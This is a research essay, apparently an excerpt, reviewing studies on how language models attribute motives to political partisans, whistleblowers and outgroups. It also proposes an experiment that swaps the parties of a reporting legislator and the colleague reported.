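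This correction is easily weakened or blocked. If party leaders ordered all three concessions as part of one deal, the concessions are closer to one piece of evidence than three, and would lower 0.6 only to 0.43. If the observer decides that hostile people offer concessions just as often, as a trick, the fraction returns to 1 and no number of concessions will change the observer's mind.

The observer in this example reasons correctly, so all of the bias comes from the starting probabilities. A value learner with the same starting probabilities would keep the bias for as long as the evidence was ambiguous, even if it applied Bayes' rule perfectly.

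### How the bias could enter a model

A language model could acquire such starting points from text in which partisans explain their opponents' behaviour. When Democrats write "Republicans want this because", they often follow it with something unkind, and Republicans do the same when writing about Democrats. A base model learns to expect both. Zell, Stockus and Bernstein (2021), in *It's their fault*, found that people credit their own party more than the other for good outcomes and blame it less for bad ones, especially if their ideology is extreme. People who feel threatened by the other party probably also write about it more. If so, the text will contain a harsher view than a survey would find.

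A persona prompt could bring out one side's view of its opponents even in a model that is fair by default. A model told to answer as a Republican will probably answer as Republicans do, including with hostile explanations of Democrats' motives. A user can unintentionally give much the same cue by mentioning their party while asking why the other side opposes a bill.

Raters could add a bias during chat training, even without intending to. Developers have people compare a model's answers and train it toward the preferred ones. If most raters lean toward one party, they may find a hostile explanation of the other party's behaviour more convincing, or not notice that it's hostile. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) suggests more generally that raters' preferences may teach a model what people expect instead of how people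 behave, but the paper doesn't test this hypothesis.

### What could cancel it out

The training text contains both parties' accounts of themselves as well as of each other. Suppose Democratic and Republican authors each attribute hostility to their own party with probability 0.2 and to the other party with probability 0.6. A model that averages over equal amounts of text from both will give 0.4 for each party. This treats the parties equally, but it is twice the probability that each party's authors give for their own side. If Democrats wrote 70% of the text, the figures would be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48 for Republicans and 0.32 for Democrats. An uneven mix of authors therefore creates a gap between the parties, though even a very uneven mix leaves a smaller gap than an individual partisan has.

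Chat training probably also rewards charity. An assistant that tells users their opponents are driven by hatred is likely to strike many raters as unfair, so training should push it toward kinder explanations. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, use a formula for the idealised result of such training:

$$\pi^*(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

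Here $\pi_0(x)$ is the base model's probability of giving answer $x$, $r(x)$ is the reward for that answer, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose the base model gives a hostile explanation 40% of the time for either party, and the reward multiplies the odds of a kind explanation over a hostile one by four. Hostile explanations then fall to 14%. But if raters favour kind explanations less strongly for one party, so that the odds only double, hostile explanations of that party fall to 25%. The chat model is kinder to both parties than the base model was, but it now has a bias that the base model didn't have.

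These influences predict different patterns:

| Influence | What it predicts | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan text, mostly from one side | The base model already sees more hatred in the party that its text attacks more | Base models trained on different mixes of text |
| Partisan text, evenly mixed | With no party in the prompt, the base model sees similar hatred in both, and more than either admits to | The model's ratings and each party's ratings of itself |
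| Persona prompt | A simulated partisan sees hatred in whichever party it opposes | The same question with the persona's party switched |
| Raters who favour one party | The chat model is harsher on one party, and its base version isn't | A chat model and its own base version |
| Reward for charity | The chat model sees less hatred in both parties than its base version | A chat model and its own base version |

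A chat model's apparent fairness is only weak evidence that it did not inherit biased judgements of opponents' motives. Its training text could be biased against one party and its raters against the other, so that the two biases offset each other. The model could also be charitable in ordinary answers but show a bias when prompted to adopt a persona. Testing both the chat model and its base model, with and without personas, would help to distinguish these cases.

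### When mistakes look like intentions

To infer a motive from an act, an observer needs some idea of how people with each motive behave. The usual assumption is that people choose what best serves their goals. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) explains that this assumption is attractive because it yields predictions for situations nobody has seen before, but notes that it is false as a description of people.

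Liu and colleagues tested whether language models make this assumption. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two Llama 3 models choices between gambles from a large human dataset and asked what a participant would choose. A perfectly calculating person takes the gamble with the highest expected value, which is the average of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Real people's choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated with the rule at 0.94 and with their actual choices at 0.61. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, it came closer to the human ones. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisier and didn't closely match either the rule or people's choices.

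The other half of the study tested how models infer preferences from choices. If someone takes candy X when they could have had both A and B, they probably like X a lot. People had ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for X, and GPT-4o's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.97. Psychologists already knew that people interpret each other's choices as if they were rational, and the models evidently do the same. Making a model's judgements more like people's therefore wouldn't correct this flaw, since people share it.

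An invented case shows what this can do to political motives. A law hurts a group, and an observer wants to know whether its sponsor meant it to. Say that everyone acts against their own aims at a rate $m$. A hostile sponsor then backs the harmful law with probability $1-m$, and a well-meaning one backs it by mistake with probability $m$, so the odds of hostility are multiplied by

$$\frac{1-m}{m}.$$

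If people make such mistakes 20% of the time, the odds that the act was intentional are multiplied by 4, and an initial probability of 0.2 rises to 0.5. If the observer believes that people make them only 2% of the time, the odds are multiplied by 49 and the probability rises to 0.92. An observer who assumes that people are competent can therefore become almost certain that a possible blunder was intentional.

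The same factor applies to both parties, so by itself it makes the observer more suspicious of everyone, not just of one side. Initial probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, for example, both rise above 0.9. The bias becomes partisan if the observer excuses one side's harmful acts as blunders and treats the other side's as deliberate, or hears about more harmful acts by one side than by the other.

It is also uncertain whether findings about gambles apply to politics. Liu and colleagues' participants could see every probability and payoff, so the experiment measured how well people choose when fully informed. Many political mistakes come from false beliefs. A model could assume that people choose sensibly and still conclude that the legislator who cut the food programme was sincerely wrong about its effects. It would mistake errors for intentions only if it also assumed that people know what their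 actions will do.

The models in that study date from 2024, and later findings are mixed. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models trained to reason before answering maximise expected gains by default, while Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences and more rational ones on tasks about beliefs. Both findings concern the models' own choices, which may differ from what they expect people to choose. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) adds that a model can make the same choices as people by a different mechanism. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) is more directly relevant. It found that OpenAI's o3 could follow instructions to play close to the theoretical optimum, but that GPT-5 was harder to steer toward playing like a human novice. Evidently, a model that can find the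 best move can't always imitate people who miss it.

Shapira and colleagues provide the best evidence on what chat training contributes. They compared 120 pairs of base and chat models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. The base model predicted these decisions better in 213 of 235 usable comparisons. The chat model usually predicted better in one-shot games (57 to 14), in choices between lotteries (62 to 28), and in the opening round of most of the repeated games. They conclude that chat training leads a model to predict behaviour that people approve of, which is accurate until players start to bluff and retaliate.

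The result complicates the idea that chat training makes a model charitable, although none of these games involved political parties, and predicting a move isn't the same as explaining it. A model that expects decent people to cooperate will judge them favorably at first. But if it also predicts that decent people rarely retaliate, it will treat retaliation as strong evidence of hostility, just as an observer who believes that people rarely blunder will treat a harmful law. Such a model could judge a party more kindly than people do when it has little information about the party, and more harshly once it has processed an account of a long political feud.

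## What tests show about the motives models attribute

Researchers have tested how favourably models write about "us" and "them", and which motives models attribute to a single person, but apparently nobody has asked models why members of rival parties take the same action. The existing experiments therefore give only indirect evidence on whether models have inherited the asymmetry that Waytz and colleagues found in people.

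### How models finish "We are" and "They are"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models write sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". After discarding short and repetitive sentences, they kept about 1,000 of each kind per model and used a classifier to label them positive, neutral or negative.

Ingroup solidarity and outgroup hostility are both measured as odds ratios. Ingroup solidarity is the odds that a "We are" sentence is positive, divided by the same odds for a "They are" sentence. Outgroup hostility is the odds that a "They are" sentence is negative, divided by the same odds for a "We are" sentence. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 20% of a model's "We are" sentences are negative, the odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. With an outgroup hostility of 2.15, the odds for "They are" sentences would be 0.54, so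 about 35% of them would be negative.

| Source of the sentences | Ingroup solidarity | Outgroup hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Web text of the kind used to train models | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| 56 models continuing the two words alone | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ models | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| The same models after training on partisan tweets | 4.61 | 6.50 |
| Chatbots in real conversations | 1.80 | 1.57 |
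| The chatbots' users | 1.86 | 2.58 |

Most of the 56 models are base models. 44 of them showed about as much ingroup solidarity as the web text, and 42 showed about as much outgroup hostility. One would expect this from models that learned the pattern from such text.

Most chat models can't continue a two-word prompt, so Hu and colleagues gave them a random sentence from the web as context and asked them to write a new one. The models' odds ratios were mostly below 2, and several models showed no clear bias. However, this comparison changes the prompt as well as the training, and the prompt seems to matter. Of the few models that could respond to both prompts, one was less biased on both measures with the chat prompt, and another was more biased on both. In 2026, *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* reported that instruction training often reduced the difference in sentiment, similar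 to the English results, but that differences in toxicity were more persistent.

The experiment with partisan tweets gives much better evidence about where the bias comes from, because it compares the same models before and after training on particular text. Hu and colleagues trained them further on posts by US Republicans and Democrats, and outgroup hostility rose from 1.83 to 6.50. After training on Republican posts, the smallest GPT-2 model wrote, "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America." Ingroup solidarity also rose, even though "We are" sentences became less positive, because "They are" sentences lost more of their positivity.

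Hu and colleagues then trained that small GPT-2 model on edited versions of the tweets. Removing half of the flattering sentences about "us", or half of the hostile ones about "them", hardly reduced either bias. Removing all the sentences of one kind reduced the bias further. When they removed all of both kinds, the bias fell to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below it, and ingroup solidarity almost disappeared. So a model can learn hostility toward groups from a moderate amount of partisan text. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the last stage of its training used only partisan tweets. Modern models are trained on such tweets mixed with much other text, and then trained for chat.

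### Conservative and liberal personas

In *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with five newer chat models and added personas. Each model wrote one set of sentences with no persona, one as a conservative and one as a liberal. GPT-4.1 then scored every sentence from 0 to 100 for favouritism toward "us" or hostility toward "them". The table shows the average hostility scores for four of the models.

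| Model | No persona | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.2 | 68.6 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 76.8 |
| Grok-3.0 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 63.6 | 91.4 | 94.7 |

Liberal and conservative personas both increased hostility in all four models, and the conservative persona increased it more. Liberal personas were generally at least as favourable toward their own side as conservative ones were toward theirs. When Prama and colleagues named the opposing party in the prompt, hostility rose by a further 9.1% for liberal personas and 7.7% for conservative ones.

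The difference between the personas is hard to interpret because GPT-4.1 was both a subject and the judge. Its scores differed from human scores by an average of 12.6 points. Averaging over many sentences removes random errors, but it wouldn't remove a tendency to score conservative language as more hostile than equally harsh liberal language. Also, no real liberals or conservatives wrote sentences for comparison. In the Pew survey that Kang and colleagues used, the hostility gap was almost the same for both parties.

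Which simulated partisan looks more hostile can also depend on whether the comparison uses the change from the model's baseline or the final score. *Persona Setting Pitfall* (2024) measured how far GPT-4o agreed with each party's value statements. Its agreement with Democratic statements fell by 2.97 on the paper's scale when it played a Republican, while its agreement with Republican statements fell by only 1.02 when it played a Democrat. But without a persona, GPT-4o scored +2.43 on the Democratic statements and −1.53 on the Republican ones, so the simulated Democrat ended up more opposed to the other party's statements (−2.55) than the simulated Republican did (−0.54).

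### Why hostile wording isn't a judgement of motive

A model could write harshly about a group without attributing hatred to it, or write politely while assuming the worst of its intentions. "They are ruining the economy" is hostile, but its writer may think that "they" mean well and don't understand economics. A sentiment classifier could easily label "They want to help, but they have no idea what they're doing" as negative, even though the sentence attributes a kind motive.

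The word "they" doesn't always refer to a rival group, either. When the models had no persona, the words that Prama and colleagues found closest in meaning to the models' use of "they" included "shiny", "multicolored" and "bobbing", so some of the sentences were probably about objects. Businesses also often use "We are" to introduce themselves to customers, which could make such sentences more positive without any loyalty to a group.

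In one sentence from the partisan GPT-2, "they" are doing everything possible to block reconciliation. This comes closer to a motive because it attributes an aim, not just a bad quality. Hu and colleagues have published their data, so someone could count how often the partisan models attribute aims and check whether the aims attributed to "them" are worse than those attributed to "us".

### Why a doctor reports a colleague

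Wu and Dreher (2026) study motive attribution directly in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*. They used a scenario that the psychologist Franziska Brotzeller and her colleagues had already given to samples of 125 and 742 people. Participants imagine working at a clinic where Dr Schmitt bills an insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or tells the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a newspaper.

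Participants rated twelve statements about Dr Bauer's motives on a six-point scale, with three statements each for duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm. They also rated Dr Bauer's moral character. Wu and Dreher had five models simulate 200 people for each ending and answer the same questions, once with each sample's version of the story. The personas included only age, gender and whether the person was a student.

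The models' average character ratings for the four endings correlated with people's at between 0.75 and 0.95. This is a lenient test because it compares only four averages. One small Llama model reached 0.92 even though it gave a doctor who kept quiet almost exactly the same rating as one who went to the newspaper.

Their explanations were less like people's. On average, the models rated concern for others 1.13 points higher than people did and duty 0.70 points higher. They rated self-interest 0.91 points lower and intent to harm 1.07 points lower. The next table uses the smaller human sample and its version of the story to show how ratings changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet.

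| Rating | Change in people's ratings | Range of changes in the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Concern for others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Intent to harm | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People took the report as strong evidence of duty and no evidence of kindness, and it made them more likely to suspect hostility. Every model took it as evidence of kindness. A habit of choosing higher or lower numbers on every question can't explain this difference, because the models and the people responded differently to the same change in the story.

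People who thought Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt tended to judge Dr Bauer's character more harshly. This link was clearly weaker in four of the five models.

None of this shows that the models are wrong. Dr Bauer is fictional, so there is no true motive, and people who suspect a whistleblower of spite may be unfair. The experiment also used only one scenario, and Wu and Dreher did not preregister their analysis.

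### Reading a motive from a model's internal state

The ratings for intent to harm may be low because the model has little internal sign of that motive, or because its training stops it from expressing one that it has. The high ratings for duty and concern raise a similar question. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) investigated this with the chat version of Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google. They gave it the same scenario, with one question per prompt.

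As a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Researchers fit the weights so that the score is high for texts with some property and low for texts without it.

Wu and Shi fitted one probe for each motive. They wrote four versions of each of 70 short stories about everyday events, such as telling a coach or a landlord something. The versions of a story differed only in the sentence explaining why the person acted, so a probe could tell them apart only by the stated motive.

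A probe's score and a rating from 1 to 6 have different units. To compare them, Wu and Shi put both on a scale where 0 is the average for stories that state the opposite motive and 1 is the average for stories that state the motive itself. They treated duty and intent to harm as opposites, and likewise concern for others and self-interest. If $s$ is the probe's score for Dr Bauer, and $s_0$ and $s_1$ are its averages for the two sets of stories, the internal reading is

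$$\frac{s-s_0}{s_1-s_0}.$$

The same formula converts the model's ratings. Suppose a probe averages −2 on stories with the opposite motive and 4 on stories with the motive itself, and gives Dr Bauer a score of 1. The internal reading is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.5. If the model's ratings for the same two sets of stories average 1.5 and 4, and it rates Dr Bauer at 3.5, the converted rating is (3.5 − 1.5) / (4 − 1.5) = 0.8, which is higher than the internal reading.

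Wu and Shi took both measurements at the same point, just before the model would answer. The rating is an average of the digits 1 to 6, weighted by the probability of each. These results are for the two endings they had decided in advance to base their conclusions on.

| Motive | Internal reading, told the clinic | Rating, told the clinic | Internal reading, told the authorities | Rating, told the authorities |
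|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For self-interest and intent to harm, both measurements are low. Wu and Shi conclude that the model represents malice weakly rather than hiding it. For duty and concern, the ratings are well above the internal readings, so the model attributes more virtue in its answers than the probes detect internally. A duty rating above 1 means that Gemma rated Dr Bauer, whose motive the scenario never gives, as more dutiful than characters explicitly described as acting from duty.

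Four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, also rated the whistleblower more favorably than people did. Outsiders can't examine those models' internal states, so it is unknown whether the same mechanism is responsible.

### How secure the probe results are

A low reading is informative only if the probe can detect the motive, so Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt. The internal reading for intent to harm rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence that only gave Dr Bauer a reason for resentment raised the reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. The probe evidently detects the motive whether it is stated or implied.

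The other probes did less well. When an added sentence made the two doctors rivals for a job, the rating for self-interest rose by 0.50 but the internal reading rose by 0.03. The low internal reading for self-interest is therefore weak evidence that the model represents little of it. A sentence about patients at risk raised the rating for concern twice as much as it raised the internal reading. If the concern probe misses some of the concern the model represents, the gap between reading and rating is partly a measurement error. The result for duty is more reliable, because the duty probe gave readings of 0.84 to 0.92 when the scenario stated that motive.

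Gemma's ratings may also understate the malice it attributes internally. The internal reading for intent to harm was 0.12 above the rating in one case and 0.15 above it in the other, which is the direction expected if the ratings were suppressed. Wu and Shi treat these differences as no different from zero because their 95% intervals include zero. But each estimate is at the very edge of its interval, which is unusual and makes the interval unreliable. The differences are roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points on the six-point scale, while Gemma's ratings for intent to harm were between 0.47 and 0.97 points below people's.

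Wu and Shi also changed the model's internal state. They averaged one layer's activations over stories stating a motive and over stories stating its opposite, then added a multiple of the difference to that layer's activations. Pushing toward intent to harm brought the ratings for both intent to harm and self-interest to about the human level. Adding these differences therefore affects the model's answers, but the differences seem to represent bad motives in general. The rating for duty hardly changed until the push was quite strong, and then fell steeply.

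Wu and Shi planned to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma to see whether chat training had removed the malice. The comparison was uninformative because the base version's ratings barely distinguished stories about opposite motives. The base version's internal readings for intent to harm were no higher than the chat version's, which is slight evidence that chat training did not remove any malice.

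### Motives in the model's own words

Rating scales present respondents with motives they might never have thought of. Brotzeller and colleagues avoided this in an earlier study by asking 201 people to explain in their own words why an insurance employee had reported colleagues' misleading advice or kept quiet about it. Wu and Shi gave Gemma the same story and had it finish the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each ending. Another language model coded all the answers without being told who had written them.

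People named a hostile motive, such as revenge or a wish to embarrass the colleagues, in 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, depending on the ending, while Gemma named one in 0% to 1%. When an added sentence gave Stephan a grudge against the colleagues, Gemma's rate rose to between 55% and 93%. A sentence of similar length about moving an armchair left it at 0% to 7%, so the increase came from the grudge and not from the extra background.

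The format may account for part of the difference between Gemma and people. Wu and Shi kept only the first sentence of each completion, while people could write several reasons, and a longer answer has more room for an unlikely motive. More importantly, no people read the version with the grudge. If 30% of people would have named a hostile motive in that version, then a single sentence would have moved Gemma from naming hostile motives less often than people do to naming them far too often.

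### Why charity doesn't rule out partisan bias

In the story used in the whistleblower experiments, Dr Bauer works with the person judging him and doesn't belong to a rival party. People usually explain their own side's acts generously, so these experiments show how charitable models are toward a colleague, but not how they treat an opponent.

A model can also attribute kinder motives to both parties than people do and still be biased. If it rated each party's hatred one point lower than Waytz and colleagues' American partisans did, the difference between its ratings of the two parties would be as large as the difference between theirs.

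How charitably the models interpret motives also depends on what the person did. When Dr Bauer kept quiet, Gemma rated him as less dutiful and less concerned for others than people did. In the insurance story, it attributed Stephan's silence to self-interest every time, compared with 81% of people's answers. If models attribute good motives mainly to conduct they rate as admirable, they could treat two parties differently without any bias tied to the parties' names. For example, a model that rates protest as admirable and border enforcement as suspect would attribute better motives to one party's typical acts.

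The effect of the grudge is more worrying, because readers can infer from party labels that rival politicians have a reason to resent each other. If labels work like the sentence about Stephan's grudge, a model that hardly ever attributes spite to a whistleblower could often attribute it to politicians. But the opposite is also possible, because chat training may have made the model especially careful with political subjects.

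### The same words from rival politicians

As of November 2026, no published study appears to have described the same act to models, once by a Democrat and once by a Republican, and asked for the motive. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) tests how models explain the successes and failures of people of different genders, races, religions and nationalities, but not parties. It examines whether models attribute the outcome to the person or to outside factors such as luck, and does not cover good or bad intentions.

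The nearest experiment, *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026), removed the names from 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b then judged each post while playing personas with various values, first with no author named and then under each leader's name. The persona prompts did not mention ideology, but the researchers separately asked each persona to place itself on a left–right scale. The table shows how much each name changed support for the same post, on a scale from −1 (reject) to 1 (support).

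| Personas | Sánchez (centre-left) | Feijóo (centre-right) | Abascal (radical right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Centre | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| Right | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.07 |

Naming any politician reduced support, and naming an opponent reduced it more, except that on the left, in posts about corruption, naming their own side's leader reduced support about as much as naming a rival. The model belongs to the same family as gpt-oss-120b, one of the five models that gave generous answers about the whistleblower Dr Bauer. Generosity toward a whistleblower and partisan reactions to politicians can evidently occur in closely related models. But Yeste and colleagues asked about support, agreement, legitimacy, offensiveness and willingness to share the post, not about motives.

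Results like these can mix two kinds of bias, which a small calculation separates. Let $a$ be how much harsher left-wing personas are on the right-wing politician than on the left-wing one, and $b$ how much harsher right-wing personas are on the left-wing politician than on the right-wing one. The mutual bias, in which each side is harsher on its opponent, is

$$\frac{a+b}{2},$$

and the lean against the right-wing politician is

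$$\frac{a-b}{2}.$$

For Sánchez and Feijóo, $a$ is 0.07 and $b$ is 0.08, so the mutual bias is about 0.07, with practically no lean. For Sánchez and Abascal, $a$ is 0.24 and $b$ is 0.06, so the mutual bias is 0.15, with a lean of 0.09 against Abascal. A study with only left-wing personas could not have separated the mutual bias from the lean.

### An experiment that swaps the parties

With few changes, the whistleblower story could test which motives models attribute to partisans. A legislator learns that a colleague has claimed expenses for trips that never took place and reports it to an ethics committee. Researchers would vary whether the legislator and the colleague are each described as a Democrat, as a Republican or without a party. They would then ask the model why the legislator made the report, using Waytz and colleagues' items about love and hatred, adapted to the story, and an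 unfinished sentence like the one about Stephan.

Varying the party of both the person reporting and the person reported matters because it can separate two possible effects. A model might attribute worse motives to Republicans regardless of whom they report. It might also attribute worse motives to anyone who reports a member of the other party. Only the first would be a bias against a party, and the second could be sensible, since hostility is a less likely explanation when someone reports a member of their own party.

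The acts must be equally believable for both parties. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% without a source to 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to share the government's position, so the drop may reflect an implausible attribution rather than dislike. Yeste and colleagues had the same difficulty, because at least 46% of their posts were implausible under one of the names, and the penalties were largest for implausible attributions. Reporting fraud, missing a vote or offering a compromise would be safer than a vote on abortion, and people could first rate how likely each act is for each party.

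The study would need many different acts, because asking a model about one ethics complaint a thousand times gives a precise answer about that complaint but very little about politics in general. Real Democrats and Republicans should judge the same acts at the same time, since the human figures from Waytz and colleagues are about whole parties in conflict, not individual legislators.

Each model would answer under three conditions: without a persona, as a Democrat, and as a Republican. If a model without a persona attributed different motives to the two parties, that would show a bias in its default judgements. With the personas, the calculation used for Spain would separate mutual suspicion from a lean against one party. If the simulated partisans were as biased against each other as real partisans are, they would be accurate simulations of biased people. If they were more biased, they would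 be caricatures. The base version of each chat model should answer the same questions, to show what chat training changes.

Adding a grudge to half of the stories would then test whether party labels already have the same effect as a grudge. If they do, an explicit grudge should change the answers much less when the story says the two legislators belong to rival parties than when it doesn't mention their parties.
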